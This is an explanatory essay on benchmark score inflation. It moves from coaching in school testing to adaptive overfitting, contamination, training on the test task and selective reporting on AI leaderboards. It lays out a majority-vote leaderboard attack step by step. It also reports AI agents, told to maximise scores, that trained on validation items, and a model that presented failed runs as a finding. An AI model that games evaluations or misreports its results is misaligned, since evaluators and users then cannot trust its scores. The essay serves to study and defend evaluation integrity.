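Neal's high-stakes use is meant to motivate teachers rather than tell them what to fix, so it isn't quite the formative use of an AI evaluation, but the conflict is similar. A company that wants to compare this year's model with last year's also has to repeat questions or at least keep them similar, and its engineers can learn from them. His ranking test would not solve the company's problem, because a release decision usually depends on an absolute level, such as whether the model refuses enough dangerous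 requests, rather than on whether it refuses more than its competitors do.

For the same reason, an AI company can't rely on the usual defence of coaching for university admissions tests, which is that the tests may still rank applicants correctly. Neal accepts that they may, if good applicants learn the tricks as easily as weaker ones. But even if coaching doesn't change the ranking, it can raise everyone's scores above a fixed standard that few of them actually meet.

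### The case for combining the uses

Some educators argue that the problem is bad tests. The American testing specialist James Popham made the best-known case for tests that are worth teaching to, arguing that preparing pupils for a test is good teaching if the test requires the skills that matter. Neal discusses a proposal by the economist Eric Hanushek for building such a test. Developers would write a bank of questions so large and varied that memorising answers or practising one format would not be worthwhile, and would draw each year's test from it at random.

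Koretz replies that the test would have to be unpredictable as well as good. Ho and Polikoff agree that a test cannot be worth teaching to if it samples the subject predictably. Neal adds that if developers write the whole question bank to the usual strict guidelines, coaches will work out the guidelines. A sufficiently varied bank might avoid this problem, but its scores would be harder to compare from year to year.

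A more modest way to combine the two uses is to use summative tests formatively. In 2003 Paul Black and colleagues described teachers in English schools doing this, for example by having pupils mark each other's papers and work out from them what to revise. This needn't spoil the final exam, as long as it has different questions and the pupils revise the subject rather than the earlier paper. Wynne Harlen argued in 2005 that evidence teachers collect while teaching can support a final judgement if they reassess it against common criteria, but that a final test usually gives too little detail to guide teaching. Ho and Polikoff report broad agreement that American state test results often also arrive too late to help teachers, which has led districts to buy additional tests to use during the year.

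High-stakes tests also produced some real gains. After the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 tied consequences for schools to their test results, maths achievement in elementary schools rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation on NAEP, according to a study that Ho and Polikoff cite. They consider this gain meaningful, but the National Research Council's 2011 review of incentive programmes found that effects on low-stakes tests were generally small and sometimes close to zero. In Texas in the 1990s, pupils at high schools at risk of a "low-performing" label became more likely to finish college and earned more at age 25. The same system did harm at better schools, which the researchers attributed to schools moving weak pupils into categories exempt from the test. The same policy can thus produce both real gains and inflated scores, and a state that removed the pressure on schools in order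 to get accurate scores might lose some of the learning. Early studies found that publishing results without attaching consequences did not bring the same benefits.

Richard Phelps rejects the theory that high stakes inflate scores. He traces the scandal to the 1980s, when a doctor named John Cannell noticed that every state using nationally normed tests claimed to be above the national average. Cannell blamed cheating and lax security, and the tests he looked at had no stakes attached. In *Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps also complains that the evidence for the theory is thin and that the 1991 study concerned an unidentified district and unidentified tests.

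The complaint about anonymity is fair, since nobody can repeat that study exactly, but it doesn't apply to the later comparisons of named states with NAEP. Cheating is also too rare to explain the largest gaps. If one classroom in twenty cheated, each would have had to raise its scores by about eight standard deviations to lift a state's average by 0.4 standard deviations, roughly New York's excess over NAEP. The 4–5% from Chicago is a minimum, but the true figure would have to be many times higher to explain a gap that large. On the tests without stakes, Koretz told Tes, a British education magazine, that formal sanctions aren't necessary as long as teachers believe that scores are what will matter for them. That is plausible, but it makes his theory harder to refute, because almost any test whose results a school publishes could then count as high-stakes.

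### When inflation was large and when it was small

Score inflation seems to have been largest where teachers could predict the test. Texas released its questions and then asked similar ones, and the accounting candidates did worse as soon as the format changed. Matching the test to the curriculum did not prevent inflation, as Koretz (2005) argues in *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores*. Kentucky's move away from multiple choice did not prevent it either.

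In the 1991 study, the gaps were also larger and more consistent in maths than in reading, as the researchers had expected from national data. The researchers did not establish why, but one possible reason is that a maths test divides more neatly into topics that teachers can drill one at a time.

Pressure also made a difference, and some schools faced more of it than others. In Texas, teachers in low-performing schools reported more test preparation than other teachers did. By 1998 the gap between black and white pupils was about half as large on the TAAS as on NAEP, and it had narrowed on the TAAS while widening slightly on NAEP. This may be partly because the TAAS was too easy to measure the progress of the strongest pupils. But if the weakest schools did the most coaching, their scores were the most inflated, and officials had the least reliable information about the pupils they most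 wanted to help. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a model's worst safety score, which the developer works hardest to improve before release.

Koretz and a colleague have proposed putting audit questions in the high-stakes test. Some would cover neglected parts of the subject, and others would ask about familiar material in an unfamiliar way. If pupils did much worse on these than on the ordinary questions, the score would be suspect. The trial results were promising in theory, according to Ho and Polikoff, but the tests had little room for extra questions, and material is often neglected because it is expensive to test.

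## How repeated use of one test set inflates its score

American teachers raised scores by changing what they taught, but a score can also overstate true performance without any teaching, when someone runs the same test many times and acts on the results. The size of this effect is simple to calculate and depends mainly on how many items the test has, how often people use it and how much they learn each time.

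### Picking the best of twenty checkpoints

Suppose a developer has a 500-item test and a checkpoint that would answer 70% of all items of this kind correctly. The checkpoint's score on these 500 will rarely be exactly 70%, because the test may by chance contain a few more or a few fewer of the items it can answer. The typical size of this chance deviation is called the standard error. For a true accuracy p and n items, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.7 × 0.3/500) = 0.0205, or about 2 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the score will fall within two standard errors of the true accuracy, between 66% and 74%.

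Now suppose she has twenty checkpoints, each with a true accuracy of exactly 70%, and she picks the one that scores highest. Their scores roughly follow a bell curve, and the largest of twenty independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winning checkpoint therefore scores on average 1.87 × 2.05 = 3.8 points above its true accuracy, or nearly 74%.

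The same calculation applies to the spam filter from earlier. With 150 validation emails and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 2.4 points, and the best of twenty equally good versions would score about 4.6 points too high. Luck alone could easily have produced the drop from 94% on the validation emails to 90% on the test emails.

Checkpoints of a single model share some of their luck, though. They learned from much the same data and are tested on the same 500 items, so a test that happens to suit one will tend to suit the others. Suppose their errors correlate at 0.75, which at this accuracy means that on about one item in ten, one of two checkpoints is right and the other wrong. Three quarters of the variance in their luck is then shared. The shared luck moves all twenty scores up or down together, so it can't affect which checkpoint wins, and it averages out to zero. The remaining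 quarter has a standard deviation of √0.25 × 2.05, or about 1 point, so the winner's score is on average 1.9 points too high, half as much as before.

Adding checkpoints increases the error slowly. With independent errors, the best of 100 would score 5.1 points too high and the best of 1,000 would score 6.6 points too high. Adding test items has a larger effect, since a test of 2,000 items halves these errors.

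In practice some checkpoints are better than others, and picking the top scorer tends to find them. If true accuracies also varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner of twenty would score about 5.4 points above the average checkpoint, and half of that lead would be real. So even this mild formative use raises the score more than it raises ability, as the argument against using one test for both purposes assumes.

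A few points can decide whether a model is released when release requires a minimum score. If the company requires 73%, a checkpoint with a true accuracy of 70% has about an 8% chance of passing. With twenty such checkpoints and independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is about 80%. A company gains the same advantage by repeatedly attempting a release test, or by entering several private variants on a public leaderboard and publishing the best. As with the spam filter, a fresh test of the winner removes the advantage.

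### When each result shapes the next attempt

The twenty checkpoints existed before the developer saw any scores, so it is easy to allow for luck. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on machine learning competitions, gives the standard guarantee. If k models are fixed in advance and scored on n items, the probability that any score differs from its true value by more than ε is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). With 10,000 items and 95% confidence, a single model's score is within 1.4 points of its true value, and the scores of 400 models are all within 2.2 points. The margin grows like √((log k)/n), so it widens slowly as more models are tested.

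This guarantee requires that the models do not depend on the test items. If a developer changes the model in response to Friday's score, the new model depends on the items through that score. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has the same weakness. It would contain the true value 95% of the time if someone drew new items for an existing model, but that rate need not hold for a model built in response to the same items.

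Suppose that after each attempt the developer learns only whether it scored above 50%, and uses the answer to decide what to try next. After 400 attempts there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of answers, and each could have led her to a different final model. A guarantee that holds whatever she does has to cover all of these models. Putting 2⁴⁰⁰ into the formula in place of 400 widens the margin from 2.2 points to about 12. Because the logarithm of 2ᵏ is proportional to k, the margin grows like √(k/n), so quadrupling the number of attempts doubles it.

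### Climbing a leaderboard with random answers

A margin of 12 points only limits how bad things could get. Blum and Hardt also describe an attack that makes the error grow at this rate. It needs no knowledge of the subject, only a leaderboard that reports scores. On a test of 10,000 yes/no items with a hidden answer key, a slightly strengthened version works like this:

1. Fill in 400 answer sheets at random and submit each one. They score about 50%, with a standard error of half a point.
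2. Take every sheet that scored below 50% and flip all its answers, so that a sheet with 49.6% becomes one with 50.4%. The average sheet now scores 50.4%.
3. Make a final sheet by giving, for each item, the answer that most of the 400 sheets give.

On a typical item, each sheet now has a 50.4% chance of being right, so on average 201.6 of the 400 votes are correct, with a standard deviation of 10. The majority is right whenever more than 200 votes are, which happens about 56% of the time. The final sheet therefore scores about 56%, more than twelve standard errors above chance, and would score 50% on any new items. (In the published version, the attacker throws away the sheets below 50% instead of flipping them. That leaves about half as many votes, and the final sheet scores about 54.5%.)

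Combining the sheets does far more damage than picking the best one:

| Random sheets submitted | Expected score of the best single sheet | Expected score of the majority sheet | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 51.0% | 51.6% | 50% |
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 400 | 51.5% | 56.3% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 51.7% | 62.5% | 50% |

Blum and Hardt simulated a competition with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 determined the public leaderboard. Their attack's score rose steadily on those 4,000 labels but stayed at chance on the other 8,000. Rounding the reported scores offers little defence, because the attack works as long as the rounding error is no larger than about 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels.

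Engineers often use hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing a model and keeping the changes that raise a chosen score. If they keep thirty changes that each seemed to add 0.2 points, some of those gains will be luck, even though no single change would look suspicious. The luck accumulates in the same way as in the majority vote.

### Limiting what a test reveals

In *The reusable holdout*, a post for Google's research blog, Hardt (2015) points out that the same danger applies to a benchmark that a company uses internally to check improvements before deploying them. He thinks attempts to stop data scientists from adapting to results are "ill-fated", and would prefer tools that make it safe to adapt.

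The reusable holdout, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe in detail, is one such tool. An analyst can examine her training data freely, but she can only reach the holdout data through a program. When she asks how accurate her latest classifier is, the program does the following:

1. It computes the accuracy on the training data and on the holdout data.
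2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, it returns the training accuracy. It varies the threshold slightly at random.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy plus some random noise, and deducts one from a budget.
4. Once the budget is gone, it stops answering.

Most of the time, she learns only that the two numbers roughly agree. When she learns more, the noise hides the influence of any single item. The idea comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group of people without revealing anyone's data. If replacing any one item would barely change the answers, she can't use them to tailor her classifier to particular items. According to Hardt, the number of safe uses grows roughly as the square of the number of holdout items. When the program returns exact scores, that number grows only in proportion to the number of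 items.

Dwork and colleagues tried this on pure noise. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on an ordinary holdout. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed within the 4-point tolerance of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes did carry information about the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

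Blum and Hardt's remedy for leaderboards, the Ladder, stores the best score so far and publishes a new one only if a submission beats it by a set margin. If the best score is 70%, the margin is 1 point and the next submission scores 70.6%, the leaderboard still shows 70%, and the competitor can't tell whether she got slightly better or much worse. If the submission scores 71.4%, the leaderboard shows 71%. Someone who submits random sheets soon stops receiving information, because each record makes the next one harder to set. Even without a margin, 400 random sheets would set only six or seven records on average. The number of possible histories is therefore far smaller than 2⁴⁰⁰, and the guarantee needs to cover only those.

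When Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions from a real competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. However, the Ladder's worst-case error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of items. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) estimates that guaranteeing an error of 0.01 would take about a million items, although the Ladder may do better in practice. The same paper notes that a competitor can defeat the Ladder by opening a new account for every submission. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) points out that the Ladder publishes the actual score at every new record, so an attacker can work out which change caused the last jump. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) reports that a modified majority attack is very effective against the Ladder, but that adding a little random noise mostly neutralises the attack.

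An AI company could apply either method to a release test. The reusable holdout needs a second estimate to compare with the hidden score. Language models usually have no training set that matches a given test, but Dwork and colleagues' proof holds for an estimate from any source, so a score on public practice items would do. The bigger obstacle is that both methods hide what an engineer most wants to know, such as which items the model failed and why, so the test remains usable as evidence for longer but is less useful for improving the model.

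### Why older benchmarks held up

By the late 2010s, thousands of papers had used the same few test sets. The theory suggested that many of the reported gains might be luck, but researchers who checked mostly found that they were not luck.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two famous image benchmarks. Models sort photographs into 1,000 categories on ImageNet and tiny pictures into ten on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 new photographs from the same website and roughly the same years as the originals, and paid workers to check the labels as the original team had done. Every model scored lower on the new photographs, by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best one fell from 83% to 72%. On CIFAR-10 the drops ranged from 3 to 15 points.

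The researchers considered three causes for the drop in scores. The first was bad luck in the new sample, but with 10,000 photographs this could explain only a point or so. The second was overfitting to the old test set through years of reuse. The third was that the new photographs were slightly harder, despite the researchers' care. Overfitting should have hurt the newest models most, since their designers had seen the most earlier results, but these models lost slightly less than older ones. AlexNet, an early model, fell by 12.5 points and the best model by 10.7. Each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and the order of the models hardly changed. The researchers could also recover almost the original scores by choosing only the easiest new photographs. Harder photographs are therefore the most plausible explanation.

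This is reassuring for ranking models with a benchmark, but less so for deciding whether to release one. Scores fell by 11 points or more with little or no overfitting, just because people repeated the same procedure with new material. The best model would have met a 75% threshold on the old photographs and missed it on the new ones. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that researchers commonly adjust training settings on the test set itself. It suggests that they may think this is reasonable as long as everyone's models get the same treatment, though equal treatment could at most preserve the ranking.

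Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the most accurate model. Kaggle shows teams their scores on one part of the test data during the competition and decides the winner on another part. The two scores usually agreed closely. Among the top submissions, where one would expect the most overfitting, the difference in accuracy was typically under 1 point. The exceptions tended to have unusual data, such as a public test set of 90 items in one competition and about 4,000 brain recordings from seven people in another. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, says such findings deeply surprised people who had worried about reuse.

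Kaggle is a favourable case, however, because competitors know that the prize depends on the hidden part and so have good reason not to pursue chance gains on the public part. Engineers have no such incentive if the test they work on all year is also used to decide on the release.

Researchers have offered several explanations for the mild results. One is the size of the test set. ImageNet developers mostly used a set of 50,000 images, whose standard error at a given accuracy is one tenth that of a 500-item test. Another, which Blum and Hardt suggest, is that people who only check whether a new model clearly beats the old one "effectively simulate" the Ladder without meaning to.

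In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) add that models resemble each other. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, rather than the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. At those models' average accuracy, this implies a correlation of about 0.6, enough to reduce the error from picking the best of twenty models by about a third. They calculate that developers can test at least four times as many similar models before the scores become unreliable.

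*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studied automatic searches for good training settings and found some overfitting from the search in about 40% of runs. Repeating the validation on different splits of the data greatly reduced it.

### What language models change

Some of these protections probably still apply to large language models, because checkpoints from one training run should be at least as similar to each other as image models from different laboratories are. But many language model tests have hundreds of items rather than tens of thousands, so their standard errors are larger.

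Language model developers also have more ways to respond to a score. ImageNet researchers and Kaggle competitors mostly worked with a training set that someone else had fixed, so they could respond to a bad score only by changing their method. Language model developers can also buy training data that targets their model's failures. Contamination can inflate the score even on a test they have never run.

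Language models also receive many scores at once, for mathematics, programming, refusals, cost and so on. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this weakens the Ladder's protection. Few submissions set a record on a single score, but with ten scores, a submission that is mediocre overall may still be the best for a user who cares mostly about programming and cost. Many more submissions therefore count as records, and each record reveals some information about the test set. For any fixed number of scores per submission, the number of test items needed grows with log k, where k is the number of submissions. But once the number of scores per submission is a large enough multiple of log k, the number of items needed grows with √k. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 then multiplies the number of items needed by ten instead of two.

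Allouah and Duchi tested a version of the majority attack on four language model benchmarks. They took two existing models and created thousands of "routers", each with a random rule for which of the two should answer each prompt. They then combined the rules that had scored well into one router. The combined router never came first on held-out items. It came first on the reused items in 48.5% of trials when the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score, and in 95.2% when it showed task-by-task results for every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. The attack took 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, far more than a human team would make by hand. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem arises in ordinary development.

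In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents based on Anthropic's Claude build machine learning models for eight tasks, including classifying images and modelling text. Each agent repeatedly changed its training program and checked the score on a validation set, making up to several hundred attempts. The paper found no overfitting on any task when agents saw only the score. Agents that learned only whether each attempt had improved on the best so far did just as well. This restriction also allows a firm guarantee about the score's accuracy, because it limits the number of possible histories. With 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible histories by the seventh improvement, and with 5,000 items the score is within 4.7 points of the true value.

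Bertran and colleagues think the agents avoided overfitting because good strategies can be described briefly. A second agent, which never saw the validation set but received a summary of at most 32 tokens (roughly, short pieces of words), came within 5% of the first agent's result in 38 of 41 cases. A summary that short can name a sensible training method but has no room to describe the quirks of thousands of validation items.

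The results changed when the researchers gave agents the validation items themselves and told them to maximise the score at all costs. For several tasks, they also made overfitting easier by shrinking the validation set or adding wrong labels. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data, often because the agent had trained on the validation items. A second agent working from a short summary could not reproduce these gains.

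The comparison doesn't establish what happens when a company develops a large language model. The agents were language models, but most of what they built was much smaller, and their validation sets had at least 5,000 items. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may have seen some of the data during pretraining, which their guarantees don't cover. Still, the experiment suggests that access to the items is riskier than repeated access to the score, so a weekly benchmark is probably riskiest when engineers study the problems the model failed.

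## Evidence of overfitting on capability benchmarks

Like the agents in Bertran and colleagues' experiment, a company that builds a large language model can train it on test items, on purpose or by accident. This contamination is one of four ways a score can become inflated. The company can also train the model on tasks that resemble the test items, build many variants and release the one with the highest score, or publish only the flattering results.

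Contamination and training on similar tasks change what the model has learned, but selective reporting doesn't change the model and misleads only outsiders. Researchers have found effects on scores from zero to about 20 percentage points, depending on the test, the model and which of the three is involved.

### New problems for an old mathematics test

GSM8K is a collection of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By 2024 the best models scored over 95% on it, but many researchers suspected that models had memorised some of the problems, which were widely available online. To test this, Zhang, Da and colleagues paid people to write 1,205 new problems of the same kind for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024).

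The researchers wanted the new problems to be exactly as hard as the old ones, whereas the photographs in the ImageNet replication were slightly harder than the originals. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took the same number of steps to solve. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the answers disagreed. They also discarded problems until the remaining answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models struggle with large numbers.

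These efforts seem to have worked. People who tried to pick out one new problem among four old ones succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two older language models that couldn't have trained on GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

Among the newer models, the largest drop in accuracy on the new problems was 8 percentage points. For two tests this size, the standard error of the difference is roughly 1.6 points at 80% accuracy, so a drop of 8 points is too large to be chance, though a drop of 2 could be. Nearly all of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop.

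Even the models whose scores dropped had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2's score fell 6 points, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for signs of contamination. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on, so they measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K problems. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops in score, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, one of the most overfitted models, assigned the problems a relatively low probability. The Llemma models' scores hardly dropped, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Contamination is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers suspect that some developers collected training data similar to the test,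 or chose their final checkpoint by its GSM8K score.

The leading models may have done well because their developers removed test problems from the training data more carefully, or because the models could solve such problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. But if a model can solve 95% of new problems, memorization can add at most 5 points to its score. The result is good evidence that the leading models could do school arithmetic, but weak evidence that their scores on harder tests were not inflated.

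### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a harder test, and memorization can help more on it. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after paying software engineers to remove flawed problems from an earlier version. It became a standard industry measure, and OpenAI considers tracking this kind of ability an important part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities.

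OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem description left out. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that a programmer could only guess. Other tests checked for work that the description didn't mention. In one case, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three although the description mentioned only one.

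Of the 138 hard problems, 59.4% were flawed. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. A perfect programmer who knew only the descriptions might therefore score around 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

Some models seemed to have information that the problem descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, the software it was working on, had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

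OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. It gave GPT-5 the official solution and 15 turns to draw out whatever the other model had memorized. A separate model checked the most serious cases to confirm that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models could reproduce details of some official fixes. Gemini reproduced one fix, down to the line numbers, from the problem's identification number alone.

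How much this raised their scores is less clear. OpenAI reports that models do better on problems they have seen, but gives no overall figure. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 of the nearly impossible problems from memory, they added 6.2 points to its score. But it may have guessed some of them, and memory may also have helped with easier problems. The flawed tests, meanwhile, lowered scores by rejecting good code. A model that remembers an unstated requirement can get credit on a problem that an excellent programmer would fail, so memory may offset the flawed tests and bring the model's score close to what its coding ability deserves.

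OpenAI concludes that improvements on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real programming. This is plausible for the last few points below the ceiling, where a model can hardly advance except by guessing or remembering what the tests require. That doesn't mean the earlier gains were false. The research group Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed" in its benchmark directory entry, *SWE-bench Verified*.

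OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Ganhotra (2026) recounts in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months later, in July, after a new audit found that about 30% of the tasks in the benchmark's public part were broken. The top score on that part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even a model that solved every sound task would have had to pass about a third of the broken ones to score that high. The top-scoring model may have remembered the answers or guessed what the tests required, or some of the tests may have been too lenient.

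Developers try to prevent contamination by searching their training data for passages that match test items. But *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on how AI agents exploit shortcuts, notes in its review of earlier work that these searches can miss reworded items. Items can also enter the training data through datasets derived from the benchmark.

### Training on the test task

A developer who has removed every test item from the training data can still prepare the model for the test, for example by adding thousands of other multiple-choice questions or choosing the data mixture that produces the best benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". They consider the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but show that it makes comparisons between models misleading.

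They divided 56 base models into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe such practices in their technical reports. Models trained with more computing power generally score higher, so the researchers adjusted for that difference. The newer models still scored 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

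The researchers then gave all 56 models the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks to prepare them for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems to prepare them for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap between the two groups shrank to half a point on both tests. Models originally trained with more computing power still scored higher afterwards, so the extra training had not erased all the differences between models.

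Since outsiders can't see most companies' training data, the researchers also tried to reproduce the gap by training copies of the older models on the extra data. The copies scored 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the newer models had. The leads disappeared when both groups were trained further.

The researchers gave MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag each in two formats, which helped them separate this effect from contamination. ARC has school science questions, and HellaSwag tests common sense. In MMLU's usual format, the question lists four options and the model picks one. In the usual format for the other two tests, the question leaves out the options, and testers check which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation.

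| Test | Lead of newer models, options not shown | Lead with options shown | Lead with options shown, after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | not significant | 7 points | not significant |
| ARC | not significant | 12 points | not significant |
| HellaSwag | not significant | 11 points | not significant |

The newer models led only when they could see the options, whereas memorising the answers would probably have given them a lead in both formats. They had probably become better at multiple-choice questions without knowing more, which Koretz would call coaching. MMLU is meant to measure knowledge, and by that standard most of the 7-point lead was inflation, even though it would carry over to new multiple-choice questions.

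The 19 points on GSM8K are harder to judge. A model that practises on mathematics problems learns to solve them, and Zhang and colleagues found that even overfitted models could solve many new ones. Someone who wants a model for homework help therefore gets a real improvement. A reader who takes the 19 points as a sign of better general reasoning would be wrong, or would at least need other evidence. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate that, for a given amount of computing power, the progress since November 2023 was about a sixth as large after equal training as in the raw scores.

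Preparation can also improve results on a test whose questions change every day. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors enter their own prompts, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, trained three versions of a small model that differed only in the share of training data from the Arena. Another language model then compared each version's answers to 500 Arena-style prompts with those of a rival model. The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the one with 30% won 42.7% and the one with 70% won 49.9%. On MMLU, all three scored between 64% and 67%, and the version with no Arena data did best.

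Arena users also repeat prompts. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they collected in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. A company that receives many of these prompts can therefore prepare for some of the next month's questions.

### Choosing a variant and publishing its score

The Arena ranks models with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each model has a strength π, and the probability that model i beats model j is πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). The website converts these strengths into scores, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes.

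Singh and colleagues examined two million of these contests and found that some companies were testing many anonymous variants at once. Meta tested 27 in March 2025, just before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March. The companies didn't have to publish the results for every variant. The researchers saw no private variants from academic laboratories and suspect that only certain companies knew they could enter them.

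To measure the role of luck, the team entered two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. But a company that could hide the lower score would have gained several places without improving its model. The team also entered two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097.

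Luck alone could have raised Meta's score by more. If all 27 variants had been equally good, with margins of error like these, the top scorer would on average have scored about 22 points too high. That is enough to gain several places on the leaderboard, although it corresponds to winning only about 53% of votes instead of 50%. When variants differ in quality, a company has a wider range of scores to choose from. Singh and colleagues simulated this case too, but they report the results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another.

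Part of such a gain is real, but customers benefit from it only if the company releases the variant that got the best score. According to Singh and colleagues, the Arena did not guarantee that the model on the leaderboard was the one available to the public.

The study shows that companies had the opportunity, but not how much they gained from it, because the researchers couldn't see the scores of other companies' private variants. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena and began the investigation because it thought the site was showing one of them too rarely. They disclose this, and anyone can check much of the public data. Their main recommendation is that the Arena permanently publish every score. This would stop companies from hiding results, but the top score would still be partly due to luck.

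Luck affects leaderboards even when nobody hides anything. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examines 14 public benchmarks and estimates how much of the leader's score comes from a favourable sample of questions. The estimate exceeded 1 percentage point on seven of them. On 12 of the 14, the data were not enough to separate the top model from at least one other. An error of a point or two is small compared with the effects of training on the test task, but it often determines which model ranks first.

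Companies can also choose which tests to report. Ganhotra gives the example of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI launched in April 2026 with a score of 73.1% on the "Expert-SWE (Internal)" benchmark, up from 68.5% for the previous model. OpenAI gave no results for competitors' models and did not explain what the test contained. There is no sign that it held back less flattering results, but outsiders can't check, because they don't know how many internal tests it ran.

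### Benchmark scores and real work

Comparing benchmark scores with performance on real work might detect inflation more directly. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against a list of what they would expect from an employee, where 100% means that Epoch could hand over the task (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each.

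In November Epoch tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. OpenAI may have prepared its model for the benchmarks more than Anthropic did.

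The result is compatible with that explanation, but also with others. Two models with the same average can have different strengths. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the index for the earlier pair, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. They scored 166 and 164 overall, but Astra was ahead in mathematics and Fable in software engineering. If Epoch's work suits one profile better than the other, a gap will appear even if neither score is inflated. The index also contains mostly tasks that are easy to grade, while Epoch's work requires judgement, and a model that is truly good at mathematics can still make errors of judgement. In October, for instance, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in an experiment, so that 22% of the runs produced no answer, and then presented these failures as an important finding.

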